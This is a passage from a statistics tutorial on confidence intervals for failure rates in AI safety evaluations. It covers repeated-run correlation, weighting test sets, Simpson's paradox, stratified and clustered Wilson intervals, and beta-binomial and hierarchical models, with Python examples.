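Subtracting W matters because item averages vary by chance even when the items are equally hard. Mustahsan and colleagues use the variance of the averages without this correction, which makes their estimate of ρ too high when there are few runs. Their estimate for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions fell from 0.428 with two runs to 0.304 with 64. If the true value were 0.3, their formula would give about 0.48 with two runs and 0.40 with four. They conclude that such questions need at least 32 runs, but much of that requirement probably comes from the missing correction.

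The calculation requires the number of failures on each item. Kaur notes that Anthropic's report on Claude 2 describes 328 harmful prompts with five responses each and says that four prompts produced a harmful response. The report doesn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate ρ or even the pooled rate.

### How far to trust an estimate from 20 items

In the worked example, removing the item that failed six times changes ρ̂ from 0.31 to slightly below zero. When all the failures come from one item, the estimator simplifies to (x − 1)/(m − 1), where x is that item's number of failures, and the estimated design effect is exactly x. If the item has a true failure rate of 50%, x is between 3 and 7 in 89% of repetitions with ten runs. The effective sample size for the same suite could therefore easily be 67 or 29.

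For normally distributed data, the standard error of ρ̂ is approximately

(1 − ρ)(1 + (m − 1)ρ) · √( 2 / (m(m − 1)(J − 1)) )

With 20 items, ten runs each and a ρ of 0.5, the standard error of the estimated ρ is 0.09, so a rough 95% interval runs from 0.32 to 0.68. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a standard error of at most 0.03, which would take nearly 190 items. The standard error formula assumes normally distributed results. Pass-or-fail results with few failures are far from normal, so the formula probably understates the error for safety suites.

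A small suite may also miss the items that fail. If 5% of the items in the population always fail and the others never do, ρ is 1, but 36% of 20-item suites would contain none of the failing items. Every run on those suites would pass, and the formula would divide zero by zero.

Chen and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they grouped runs by random seed. The seed accounted for 2.0% of the variance in an analysis of three seeds and 68.8% in an analysis of nine.

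With so few items, an evaluator should show how the result changes over a range of plausible correlations instead of relying on one estimate.

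## Adding up different test sets

The agreement between repeated runs affects how wide an interval should be, but it doesn't change the pooled rate itself. Test sets of different difficulty do affect the rate. If a suite has several test sets, and the model fails a share p̂ₕ of the nₕ runs in set h, the pooled failure rate is

p̂ = Σ (nₕ / n) · p̂ₕ

The pooled pass rate is an average of the sets' pass rates, weighted by each set's share of the runs. The run counts therefore determine how much each set affects the result, even if the evaluator ran one set more often only because it was cheaper.

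Suppose model A fails 1 of 100 runs on mild prompts and 20 of 100 on adversarial prompts, which are written to trick it. Its pooled failure rate is 10.5%. With 180 mild runs and 20 adversarial ones, the same two failure rates would give a pooled rate of 2.9%.

Pass rates can differ widely between real test sets. Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, tested each model on ten safety policies with 25 prompts per policy. The average pass rate was 95.7% for misinformation and 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. A model that passed 70% of all prompts and 24.3% of the privacy and impersonation prompts would drop to 66% overall if the number of those prompts doubled and its pass rate on them stayed the same. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) studied 19 benchmarks and found that pruning over-represented subdomains substantially shifted the total score where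 performance was uneven, but had little effect elsewhere.

The choice of weighting also arises in evaluation software. According to its *groups and benchmarks*, lm-evaluation-harness weights each subtask by its size by default. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, Inspect can calculate its "all" figure over samples or over groups. Two teams could therefore publish different totals from identical results.

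### A reversal

Now suppose model B fails 4 of 180 mild runs and 5 of 20 adversarial runs. Its failure rate is higher than A's on both sets, but its pooled rate is much lower.

| Failure rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild prompts | 1/100 = 1.0% | 4/180 = 2.2% |
| Adversarial prompts | 20/100 = 20.0% | 5/20 = 25.0% |
| Pooled | 21/200 = 10.5% | 9/200 = 4.5% |
| Both sets weighted equally | 10.5% | 13.6% |
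| 90% mild, 10% adversarial | 2.9% | 4.5% |

A two-sample test on the pooled counts gives z = 2.28 and a p-value of 0.02, so an evaluator would call B significantly safer. The pooled Wilson intervals are 7.0% to 15.5% for A and 2.4% to 8.3% for B. An evaluator can't detect the reversal from any interval around a pooled count, and more runs in the same proportions would only make B's advantage look more certain.

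This is an example of Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives a case from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the share of known cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China overall but lower in Italy within every age group. A reversal can occur only if the groups have different rates and the two sides being compared have different mixes of groups. Here, half of A's runs are adversarial, compared with a tenth of B's. If both models had the same share of runs in each set, the difference between their pooled rates would lie between the smallest and largest differences on the individual sets, so no reversal could occur.

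The encyclopedia also cites simulations in which reversals appeared in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. This is only mildly reassuring, because evaluators don't choose their mixes at random. They may run more adversarial prompts on a model that already worries them, or combine old logs from projects with different aims.

Using the same mix for every model prevents reversals, but the total can still hide a decline. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three models to reduce gender bias and retested them on nine kinds of bias. The combined results improved for most of them. But on questions that gave too little information for a definite answer, accuracy on physical appearance fell significantly in all three models. These questions made up half of the test both before and after training, and gains on the other half hid the losses.

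In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that an attack success rate estimates a probability defined partly by a distribution of harmful prompts, and that comparing two such rates makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are comparable. They liken the mistake to comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, a problem that a confidence interval cannot fix.

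A better way to compare A and B is to calculate the difference in failure rates within each set, then average the differences. The Mantel–Haenszel method, which SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* describes, gives each set the weight n_A·n_B/(n_A + n_B), where n_A and n_B are the two models' runs on that set. Here the mild set gets 79% of the weight. B's failure rate is 2.0 percentage points higher than A's, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points lower to 6.7 points higher. This removes the apparently significant evidence that B is safer, but doesn't establish that B is less safe.

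### Strata and declared weights

The right interval for a combined rate depends on what the test sets stand for. If they are the categories the evaluator wants to report on, statisticians call them *strata*. Repeating the evaluation would use the same categories, so the choice of sets adds no error. If the sets stand for a larger range of sets that the evaluator could have used, they are *clusters*, and the choice of sets adds error. Contreras's ten policies are strata for a claim about those policies, but they are closer to clusters for a claim about safety in general, which Contreras acknowledges others may define more narrowly or broadly.

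For strata, the evaluator declares a weight wₕ for each set, with the weights adding up to 1, and estimates the rate as Σ wₕp̂ₕ. If the runs are independent, the variance is

Σ wₕ² · p̂ₕ(1 − p̂ₕ) / nₕ

When the evaluator runs items more than once, each set's variance should instead be the one for the same items or the one for new items, depending on which the claim is about. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) takes a similar approach, giving every benchmark equal weight and combining the variances to get error bars.

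Equal weights aren't neutral either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) concedes that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark in two essentially doubles its weight in the paper's method for combining scores. Weights based on expected use or severity of harm are easier to defend, but rare and catastrophic requests may count for almost nothing if the weights are based on use. The evaluator should choose the weights before seeing the results, because a different choice could make the same model look much safer.

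Sometimes the weights hardly matter. *GENEB* (2026), a comparison of 40 genomic models on 100 tasks, ranked the models first with equal weight for each task and then with equal weight for each of 13 categories. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.988.

### The stratified Wilson interval

To put an interval around a weighted rate, Yan and Su (2010), in *Stratified Wilson and Newcombe Confidence Intervals for Multiple Binomial Proportions*, proposed a stratified form of the Wilson interval. Their simulations found satisfactory coverage. With vₕ = p̂ₕ(1 − p̂ₕ)/nₕ, the method first replaces z = 1.96 with a smaller value:

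z* = z · √(Σ wₕ²vₕ) / Σ wₕ√vₕ

It then calculates ordinary Wilson limits for each set with z* and adds them up, using the declared weights:

lower limit = Σ wₕLₕ, upper limit = Σ wₕUₕ

Adding up the ordinary 95% limits would make the interval too wide, because the sets' estimates are unlikely to all be far off in the same direction. The smaller z* corrects for this. With K equally weighted sets of equal variance, z* is z/√K.

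For model B with equal weights, z* is 1.77. The limits are 0.9% and 5.1% for the mild set and 12.1% and 44.7% for the adversarial set. Averaging them gives an interval of 6.5% to 24.9% around the weighted rate of 13.6%. Most of the width comes from having only 20 adversarial runs, which the pooled interval concealed. With the `wilson` function given earlier, the calculation in Python is:

```python
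from math import sqrt
from scipy.stats import norm

def stratified_wilson(x, n, w, level=0.95):
    z = norm.ppf((1 + level) / 2)
    se = [wi * sqrt(xi / ni * (1 - xi / ni) / ni)
          for xi, ni, wi in zip(x, n, w)]
    z_star = z * sqrt(sum(s * s for s in se)) / sum(se)
    limits = [wilson(xi, ni, 2 * norm.cdf(z_star) - 1)
              for xi, ni in zip(x, n)]
    low = sum(wi * lim[0] for wi, lim in zip(w, limits))
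    high = sum(wi * lim[1] for wi, lim in zip(w, limits))
    return low, high

print(stratified_wilson([4, 5], [180, 20], [0.5, 0.5]))
```

The R package cicalc has a version of this interval in *R/prop_ci.R*, but its output can mislead in two ways. If the user supplies no weights, the function calculates weights that make the interval narrow, which favours sets with rates near zero. For model A, about 91% of the weight would go to the mild prompts, giving a weighted failure rate of 2.6%. The function also returns the plain pooled rate as its estimate, even when the limits use other weights. For model B with equal weights, it would report an estimate of 4.5% with an interval of 6.5% to 24.9%.

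Sets without failures cause a different problem. If no set has any failures, the formula for z* divides zero by zero, and the R function stops with an error. If only one set has failures, z* equals z, so the method adds up the sets' full 95% limits. For example, if four sets have 50 runs each and all ten failures are in one set, the stratified interval with equal weights is 2.8% to 13.6%, compared with 2.7% to 9.0% for the pooled Wilson interval.

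One remedy is to combine each set's distance from estimate to limit in the same way as standard errors. The upper limit is then the weighted rate plus √(Σ wₕ²(Uₕ − p̂ₕ)²), where Uₕ is the ordinary upper Wilson limit for set h. The lower limit subtracts the matching term, calculated from the lower Wilson limits. In the example, this gives an interval of 2.8% to 9.5%.

An evaluator can also compute a stratified Jeffreys interval by drawing a rate for each set from its own posterior, taking the weighted average, and repeating this many times to find the middle 95% of the averages. But each set's prior adds half a failure. With ten sets of 20 runs and no failures, the interval would be about 0.8% to 4.8%, which would make it look as if the model sometimes fails, solely because of the priors.

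### Clusters

When the sets are clusters, four sets count as only four observations, however many runs each contains. In the example below, each of four sets has five items with ten runs per item, and there are again 10 failures in 200 runs.

| Test set | Failures on each item | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2% |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4% |
| 4 | 7, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 14% |

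If the sets are equally weighted strata and the runs are independent, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. If the sets are clusters, the standard error is the standard deviation of the four rates, 6.2 points, divided by √4, or 3.1 points. A standard deviation based on four values is uncertain, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 3.18 (from the t distribution with three degrees of freedom) instead of 1.96. The margin of error is then 9.9 points, compared with about 3 for strata.

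The resulting interval is −4.9% to 14.9%. A pass rate can't be negative, so the normal approximation fits poorly here, but the width is reasonable because four test sets provide little information about others. More runs or items in the same four sets would add little to that information, just as more runs of the same items add little information about new items.

*Single rate*, part of the documentation for the R package ratesci, warns that a random-effects analysis, which estimates how much rates vary between sets, may not be meaningful with few sets. It also offers a prediction interval for the rate in a new set, rather than for the average over all sets. In the example, a simple prediction interval for another set of the same size extends up to 27%.

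### Testing whether the sets differ

Some evaluators may want to test whether the sets have equal failure rates before pooling them. The usual test calculates

Q = Σ nₕ(p̂ₕ − p̂)² / (p̂(1 − p̂))

and compares it with a chi-squared distribution that has one degree of freedom fewer than there are sets. For the four sets, Q is 12.2 and the p-value is 0.007. The approximation is doubtful when each set is expected to have only 2.5 failures, but an exact test gives a similar p-value of 0.009.

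Both tests treat all 200 runs as independent, although one item accounts for seven of the ten failures. To allow for this, the evaluator can shuffle whole items between sets, keeping each item's ten runs together, and recalculate Q. About 87% of the possible arrangements give a Q at least as large as the observed one. The sets do differ on these particular items, but set 4's high rate comes from one bad item that had to be in one of the sets, so there is no evidence that set 4 represents a more dangerous category.

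The tests are also likely to miss a real difference, because they have little power at small counts. Suppose two sets have true failure rates of 2% and 10%, with 50 independent runs each. Fisher's exact test would find a significant difference only about 19% of the time, and the chi-squared test about 38%. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that the sets are alike, and the decision to pool them shouldn't depend on it.

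### What to report

A single pooled rate is defensible if the sets are batches of the same kind of item and there is no reason to expect their pass rates to differ. It is also defensible if the number of runs from each set matches weights the evaluator would have declared anyway, and every model in the comparison has the same mix of runs. In both cases the report should give the number of runs from each set so that readers can see the weights.

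In other cases, readers need a rate and an interval for each set. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that models with similar total accuracy could have quite different strengths and weaknesses across categories. But the sets may be tiny. Bowyer and colleagues point out that FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, has 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that most ways of choosing ten examples from a set of reasoning tasks could not reliably rank two models unless the models differed by almost 15 points. When sets are too small, a hierarchical model can help by sharing information between them.

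A report should give the worst set's failure rate separately when good results on other sets cannot make up for it. For example, few people would think that a model's care with copyright makes up for its help with biological weapons. But the worst observed rate tends to be higher than that set's true rate, because the evaluator picks the set after seeing the results. If ten sets of 25 independent runs all have a true failure rate of 5%, the worst will show a rate of 12% or more in about three-quarters of evaluations.

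Separate intervals also produce false alarms. Suppose 5% is the highest failure rate a developer allows, and an evaluator flags any set whose Wilson lower limit is above it. With 25 runs per set, a flag takes at least four failures. If all ten sets have a true failure rate of exactly 5%, each has a 3.4% chance of a false flag, but the chance of at least one is 29%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of sets, so each of the ten intervals would use a 99.5% confidence level. A flag then takes at least five failures, and the chance of any false flag falls to 7%. But the correction also widens the interval for one failure in 25 from 0.7%–19.5% to 0.4%–29.6%, and makes real problems harder to detect.

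An upper limit for the worst set's true failure rate needs no such correction. Whichever set is truly worst, its Clopper–Pearson upper limit has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, and the largest of the ten upper limits is at least as high. If the highest count in the ten sets is three failures in 25 independent runs, the evaluator can report with at least 97.5% confidence that no set has a true failure rate above 31%.

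## Intervals that allow for repeated runs

An interval for the wider-population rate has to allow for how often runs of the same item agree, so calculating it requires the number of failures on each item as well as the total. Several methods use these counts, and on a suite of 20 items with a few failures, the choice of method can move the upper limit by ten percentage points.

### One outcome per item

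The simplest remedy is to reduce each item to a single pass or failure and compute a Wilson or Jeffreys interval from those J outcomes. This works well in pattern B, where one item fails every run and the rest never fail. The count becomes 1 failure in 20 items, and the Wilson interval widens from 2.7%–9.0% to 0.9%–23.6%.

In pattern A, where ten items fail once each, the evaluator needs a rule for items with mixed results. If one failed run fails the item, 10 of the 20 items fail and the Wilson interval is 29.9% to 70.1%. If the majority of runs decides, none of the 20 items fail and the interval is 0% to 16.1%. Neither interval estimates the share of runs that fail. The share of items with at least one failure also rises with the number of runs. An item that fails 5% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten runs.

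Anthropic's figure for Claude 2, 4 harmful prompts out of 328, is such a count. Kaur calculates an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% from it, but points out that users receive responses rather than prompts. With five responses per prompt, the four prompts could have produced from 4 to 20 harmful responses out of 1,640, or 0.2% to 1.2%.

An evaluator who wants to keep the original rate can use only the first run of each item. Those 20 results are exactly binomial for the wider population, so the ordinary intervals apply. This discards the other 180 runs. In pattern A, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten failures happened on a first run, and the evaluator would then report 0 failures in 20 runs. This method makes sense only if ρ is close to 1.

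### Wilson and Jeffreys with an effective sample size

A less wasteful method keeps all the runs but gives each one less weight. The evaluator estimates ρ from the item counts, uses it to calculate an effective sample size, and multiplies that by the observed failure rate to get an effective number of failures. The evaluator then enters both numbers, unrounded, into the usual Wilson or Jeffreys formula.

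Saha, Miller and Wang (2015), in *A Comparison of Some Approximate Confidence Intervals for a Single Proportion*, derive the same Wilson interval directly from the variance for clustered data. Writing D for the design effect, its centre is

(x + D·z²/2) / (n + D·z²)

This interval adds D times as many imaginary trials as the ordinary Wilson interval, or about 38 instead of four in pattern B.

If the number of runs varies between items, their formula replaces m in the design effect with Σmᵢ²/n, where mᵢ is the number of runs of item i. This is larger than the average number of runs, which Anglin suggests. For ten items with 5 runs each and ten with 15, the average is 10 but Σmᵢ²/n is 12.5, so at ρ = 0.5 the design effect is 6.75 instead of 5.5.

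For pattern B, the estimate of ρ is 1, the effective count is 1 in 20, and the intervals are again 0.9% to 23.6% for Wilson and 0.5% to 21.1% for Jeffreys. For pattern A, the estimate is −0.05. Saha and colleagues kept negative estimates in their simulations. Doing so here would raise the effective sample size to 362 and narrow the Wilson interval to 3.2% to 7.8%. For repeated runs, setting a negative estimate to zero, as before, and keeping the pooled interval of 2.7% to 9.0% is safer.

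Most real suites fall between these two, as does pattern C, in which one item fails six of its ten runs and four others fail once each. Its estimated ρ is 0.31, which gives an effective count of 2.6 failures in 52.6 runs. The Wilson interval is 1.6% to 14.5% and the Jeffreys interval is 1.3% to 13.4%.

These limits treat ρ as known. To allow for the error in estimating it, the biostatisticians Natalie Dean and Marcello Pagano proposed multiplying the effective sample size by (z/t)², where t is the corresponding value from the t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of items minus the number of test sets. With 20 items in one set, t is 2.09 and the factor is 0.88. The Wilson interval then becomes 1.5% to 15.4% for pattern C and 0.8% to 25.4% for pattern B.

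SciPy's `binomtest` accepts only whole numbers, so the code below implements the Wilson formula directly. It estimates ρ with the `icc` function given earlier.

```python
from math import sqrt
from scipy.stats import beta, norm, t

def clustered(failures, m, level=0.95, adjust=True):
    J = len(failures)
    n = J * m
    p = sum(failures) / n
    rho = max(0.0, icc(failures, m))
    n_eff = n / (1 + (m - 1) * rho)
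    tail = (1 - level) / 2
    z = norm.ppf(1 - tail)
    if adjust:
        n_eff *= (z / t.ppf(1 - tail, J - 1)) ** 2
    x_eff = p * n_eff
    mid = (x_eff + z * z / 2) / (n_eff + z * z)
    half = z / (n_eff + z * z) * sqrt(x_eff * (1 - p) + z * z / 4)
    post = beta(x_eff + 0.5, n_eff - x_eff + 0.5)
    return (mid - half, mid + half), (post.ppf(tail), post.ppf(1 - tail))

print(clustered([6, 1, 1, 1, 1] + [0] * 15, 10))
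```

The function stops with an error if no run fails, because ρ then has no estimate.

### How well the adjusted intervals cover

Survey statisticians have tested these intervals most thoroughly. In *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, Franco, Little and colleagues (2018) simulated populations divided into four strata and sampled whole clusters of one, three, five or seven people. They varied the sample size from 30 to 280, the true rate from 5% to 30% and ρ from almost 0 to 0.25. They drew 10,000 samples for each of the 648 combinations.

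When they estimated the design effect from the spread of cluster totals in each stratum, every type of interval had too little coverage under clustering. When they used the true design effect, serious shortfalls in coverage became rare for every interval except Wald. They conclude that the main weakness is the estimate of the effective sample size, and that the choice between Wilson and similar intervals matters much less.

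To improve the estimate, they assumed a single ρ for all four strata. This raised coverage and widened the intervals by an average of 6.9%. Dean and Pagano's factor widened them by 6.8% and did almost as well. In clusters of seven, configurations with 94% to 96% coverage under Dean and Pagano's factor had 94% to 97.5% under the shared ρ. Neither method was enough when clusters were large and ρ was high. In the worst setting, clusters of seven with ρ = 0.25, even Clopper–Pearson's coverage fell below 95%, though by no more than 1.5 percentage points.

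A shared ρ helps by combining information from several strata, so it offers little to a safety suite with a single test set. With equal runs per item, the shared-ρ formula then gives almost the same design effect as the simple one. In the simulations, the typical error in the effective sample size fell by only 6% to 15% when all strata had the same rate and sampling fraction, and by up to 56% when they differed. The modelled estimate was also too large when failures were fairly rare and clustering was strong. At a 10% rate, with clusters of seven and ρ = 0.25, it was on average a third too large. The overestimate could be worse for suites with ten runs per item and a higher ρ.

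Franco and colleagues also excluded every sample with an estimated variance of zero, which includes every sample with no failures. This removes many samples when the failure rate is low. For example, with 30 independent trials and a 5% failure rate, 21% of samples contain no failures. The coverage figures therefore apply only to samples with at least one failure. They may also slightly understate coverage, because a sensible interval after zero failures would usually have contained the true rate. An earlier simulation by Franco, Little and colleagues, in *Coverage Properties of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, made the same exclusion. It also kept the effective sample size between 5 and twice the actual sample size, to avoid absurd values.

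Saha and colleagues report better results for data more like those from a small evaluation suite. They generated 10,000 datasets for each of 180 combinations of rate, ρ and cluster sizes, and compared 15 methods. The adjusted Wilson interval had a median coverage of 95.0%. The table gives coverage in per cent and average width in percentage points for 20 clusters of about 12 observations each and a true rate of 5%.

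| Method | Coverage, ρ = 0.1 | Width, ρ = 0.1 | Coverage, ρ = 0.5 | Width, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted Wilson | 96.5 | 9.0 | 95.3 | 16.4 |
| Survey version of Wilson | 97.4 | 9.7 | 95.9 | 17.2 |
| Survey version of Clopper–Pearson | 99.1 | 10.3 | 98.9 | 18.8 |
| Adjusted Wald | 97.2 | 8.6 | 95.6 | 15.1 |
| Beta-binomial profile likelihood | 96.2 | 8.4 | 94.3 | 14.7 |

The Wald interval seems to perform fairly well here, but its coverage dropped to 92.1% at a 25% rate with ρ = 0.5. The simulation used data from a beta-binomial model and did not go below a 5% failure rate, so it is weak evidence about suites in which 1% of runs fail.

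Two later methods are designed for small samples. *Confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for a single proportion* (Short, 2019) adds a continuity correction to the clustered Wilson interval to account for counts being whole numbers. The corrected interval's coverage was closer to the nominal level than that of existing methods when samples were small and each cluster had at least five measurements. Ten runs per item would meet the cluster-size condition. *Accurate Confidence Intervals for Proportion in Studies With Clustered Binary Outcome* (Shan, 2020) uses simulation to build intervals that almost always reach their nominal coverage. The best version uses the Wilson score to determine which datasets count as more extreme than the observed one.

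### The dispute over fractional sample sizes

Pattern C has an effective count of 2.6 failures in 52.6 runs. Survey statisticians routinely use fractional counts like these. The limits of the Clopper–Pearson and Jeffreys intervals are quantiles of Beta distributions, whose parameters can be fractions, and the Wilson formula also works with fractional counts. Franco and colleagues treat the binomial model with an effective sample size as a working approximation.

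Kaur rejects using an effective sample size in the Clopper–Pearson interval. That interval is defined for a whole number of independent trials, which an effective sample size is not. In the reporting template, Kaur asks for a Clopper–Pearson interval on the actual counts and a second interval from either a beta-binomial model or generalized estimating equations, a regression method that calculates its standard error from the spread between clusters.

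The objection is correct in theory. The design effect matches the variance of the pooled rate but not the rest of its distribution, so Clopper–Pearson loses its coverage guarantee, its main advantage, when it uses the effective sample size. With 20 items, ten runs each, a true failure rate of 5% and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 36. A binomial model with 36 trials gives zero failures 15.8% of the time, but a beta-binomial model of all 200 runs, with the same failure rate and ρ, gives zero failures only 5.1% of the time.

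In simulations, though, the fractional version has mostly been too wide. Its median coverage was 96.5% in Saha and colleagues' study and about 99% in the cases in the table, and Franco and colleagues found at most a small shortfall in coverage. Kaur's alternatives are not clearly safer. The simplest interval from generalized estimating equations had a median coverage of 93.7% in Saha and colleagues' study, and its coverage was below 94% in about three-quarters of the results.

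Kaur's other interval, Clopper–Pearson on the actual counts, is reasonable for the fixed suite, where unequal pass rates across items make the binomial formula conservative. It can be badly wrong for new items. In pattern B it runs from 2.4% to 9.0%, and a reader who saw it first might take it for the main result. An evaluator can use a fractional effective sample size as long as the report calls the interval approximate. Wilson is the more natural choice here, since its coverage was never guaranteed.

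### A beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial model describes the whole distribution of counts. Each item's failure rate comes from a Beta distribution with mean p, and its runs are independent given that rate. The probability of x failures in m runs of one item is

C(m, x) · B(x + a, m − x + b) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function, a = pd, b = (1 − p)d and d = 1/ρ − 1. Multiplying these probabilities over the items gives the likelihood of the whole table of results, as a function of p and ρ.

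One can compute an interval from this model by profile likelihood. For each p, software finds the ρ that makes the data most likely, and the interval contains every p whose best log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the overall maximum. The interval is 2.5% to 8.6% for pattern A and 0.3% to 20.2% for pattern B. Saha and colleagues found that these intervals were usually among the shortest, with a median coverage of 94.3%, though adjusted Wilson was more consistent.

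Bowyer and colleagues fit the same model using Bayesian inference. They give p a uniform prior and d an exponential prior with mean 1, draw many pairs of values from these priors, and weight each pair by the likelihood of the observed counts. The interval is the middle 95% of the weighted values of p. In their simulation of clustered questions, this method had the right coverage at every sample size. No other method did, including intervals that ignored the clusters and Miller's normal approximation with clustered standard errors.

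Like Bowyer and colleagues' simpler simulation, this one drew the true values from the same priors that the Bayesian analysis used, which favours that analysis. Its Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals were the ordinary ones, with no adjustment for clustering. Bowyer and colleagues write that they know of no readily available frequentist method for such data, although Saha and colleagues had compared more than a dozen such methods ten years earlier. The result therefore supports modelling the clusters, but it doesn't show that a Bayesian model outperforms a Wilson interval that uses an effective sample size.

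The prior on d also strongly constrains ρ. It implies a median ρ of 0.59, a 95% range from 0.21 to 0.98, and a probability of about one in 8,000 that ρ is below 0.1. This fits the coding and question-answering benchmarks with measured correlations reasonably well, but not a safety suite whose worst item fails 20% of the time, because ρ for that suite cannot exceed 0.2.

With these priors, pattern B gives an interval of about 1% to 20%, close to the intervals from the other methods. Pattern A gives about 5% to 19%, with a posterior mean of about 10%, although only 5% of the runs failed. The prior on d makes it hard for the data to shift the posterior toward weak agreement between runs of the same item. If runs agree strongly, failures should cluster on a few items, so ten items with one failure each are easier to explain with a higher average rate. Replacing the prior on d with a uniform prior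 on ρ lowers the interval for pattern A to about 3% to 11% and hardly changes the interval for pattern B.

The following code uses the uniform prior. Replacing the two lines that define `rho` and `d` with `d = rng.exponential(size=draws)` gives Bowyer and colleagues' version.

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import betabinom

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)

def bayes_clustered(failures, m, draws=200_000):
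    p = rng.uniform(size=draws)
    rho = rng.uniform(size=draws)
    d = 1 / rho - 1
    logw = sum(betabinom.logpmf(x, m, p * d, (1 - p) * d)
               for x in failures)
    w = np.exp(logw - logw.max())
    sample = rng.choice(p, size=20_000, p=w / w.sum())
    return np.quantile(sample, [0.025, 0.975])

print(bayes_clustered([1] * 10 + [0] * 10, 10))
```

An evaluator who uses this model should state the prior on ρ and show the result under at least one other prior. A suite with only a few failures rarely contains enough information about ρ to keep the choice of prior from substantially affecting the interval.

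### Resampling whole items

The ordinary bootstrap resamples individual runs, which separates runs of the same item. A cluster bootstrap instead draws 20 items with replacement, takes all ten runs of each, and calculates the pooled rate. The interval is the middle 95% of the rates from thousands of repetitions. The method requires no estimate of ρ and no assumption about the distribution of item rates.

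It does assume that the 20 items represent the population well, and that assumption fails here. In pattern B, the number of copies of the bad item in each resample follows a binomial distribution with mean 1, so the interval runs from 0% to 15%. Its upper limit is far below Wilson's 23.6% because no resample can contain a kind of bad item that the suite missed. In pattern A, the interval is 3.0% to 7.0%, narrower than the pooled one. Like the ordinary bootstrap interval, this interval has zero width if no run fails. Arawjo's advice against the bootstrap for fewer than 100 observations applies here to the number of items.

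The table compares the 95% limits for new items, in per cent. The observed rate is 5% in both patterns.

| Method | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Wilson | 2.7 to 9.0 | 2.7 to 9.0 |
| Wilson, effective sample size | 2.7 to 9.0 | 0.9 to 23.6 |
| The same with Dean and Pagano's factor | 2.6 to 9.3 | 0.8 to 25.4 |
| Jeffreys, effective sample size | 2.6 to 8.7 | 0.5 to 21.1 |
| Beta-binomial, profile likelihood | 2.5 to 8.6 | 0.3 to 20.2 |
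| Beta-binomial, Bowyer and colleagues' priors | about 5 to 19 | about 1 to 20 |
| Beta-binomial, uniform prior on ρ | about 3 to 11 | about 1 to 20 |
| Resampling items | 3.0 to 7.0 | 0.0 to 15.0 |

For a suite of this size with at least a few failures, Wilson with an effective sample size and Dean and Pagano's factor is a sensible default. It needs no prior, readers can check it with a calculator, and it has done well in the simulations. However, its estimate of ρ can be far off, and in pattern A the estimate defaults to zero, so the evaluator should also show the interval for one or two larger values of ρ.

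### Mixed and hierarchical models

A suite may have more structure than runs within items. Items may come from templates, templates from test sets, and several models may have attempted all of them. A mixed model can include each of these as a source of variation. The usual version works on the log-odds scale:

log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = μ + uᵢ

where μ is the log-odds of failure for a typical item and uᵢ, the deviation of item i, comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Further terms can represent templates, test sets or models. A hierarchical Bayesian model has the same form, with priors on μ and on each standard deviation.

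In 2025, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute introduced HiBayES, a framework for fitting hierarchical Bayesian models to AI evaluations. It is meant for nested data, including evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, and it lets an evaluator compare statistical models with different structures. Franco and colleagues did not test hierarchical Bayesian models, but they also thought the approach deserved consideration.

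The main advantage of a hierarchical model is *partial pooling*, which means estimating each item's failure rate from the other items' runs as well as its own ten, while still allowing for differences between items. The model moves each item's estimate towards the average, and moves it further when items seem alike or have few runs. The beta-binomial model does this too, and its arithmetic is simple. With p and ρ set to their estimates for pattern C, the estimated failure rate of an item with x failures in ten runs is (x + 0.11)/12.2. The item that failed 60% of its runs gets an estimate of 50%, those that failed once get 9.1%, and those that never failed get 0.9%. The average over all 20 items is still 5.0%.

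The pull works the same way between test sets. The estimate for a set of ten runs with no failures also uses data from the other sets, so it ends up above zero, with a narrower interval than the set would have alone. This is reasonable if the sets test similar things, but it could hide a real danger if one set tests something quite different, such as help with biological weapons when the others test rudeness.

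A mixed model can also produce the wrong summary, because converting μ from log-odds to a rate gives the failure rate of a typical item, not the average over items. If μ is −5 and σ is 3, a typical item fails 0.7% of the time, but the average failure rate is 7.6% because a few items fail often. An interval for μ, converted to a rate, would describe the typical item. To get an interval for the average failure rate, the software has to average over the distribution of uᵢ before it calculates the interval.

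The prior on σ matters as much as the prior on ρ. An analyst might choose one that keeps σ near 1, a common default on the log-odds scale. With μ = −3, that value gives an average failure rate of 7% and a ρ of only about 0.07. Such a prior assigns low probability to strong agreement between runs, and so errs in the opposite direction from Bowyer and colleagues' prior. Pattern B, in which one item always fails and the rest never do, does little to help estimate σ, because its likelihood keeps rising as σ grows. With four test sets, only four observations inform the standard deviation between sets, so the prior largely determines it.

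### Intervals for the same items

For the fixed suite, the evaluator wants to estimate the average of the 20 items' failure rates. One Bayesian approach gives each item its own Jeffreys prior, draws a failure rate for each item from its posterior, and averages the draws. But each prior adds half a failure, so the 20 priors together add 10. Stratified Jeffreys intervals for test sets have the same flaw, but it is much worse here because there are more priors.

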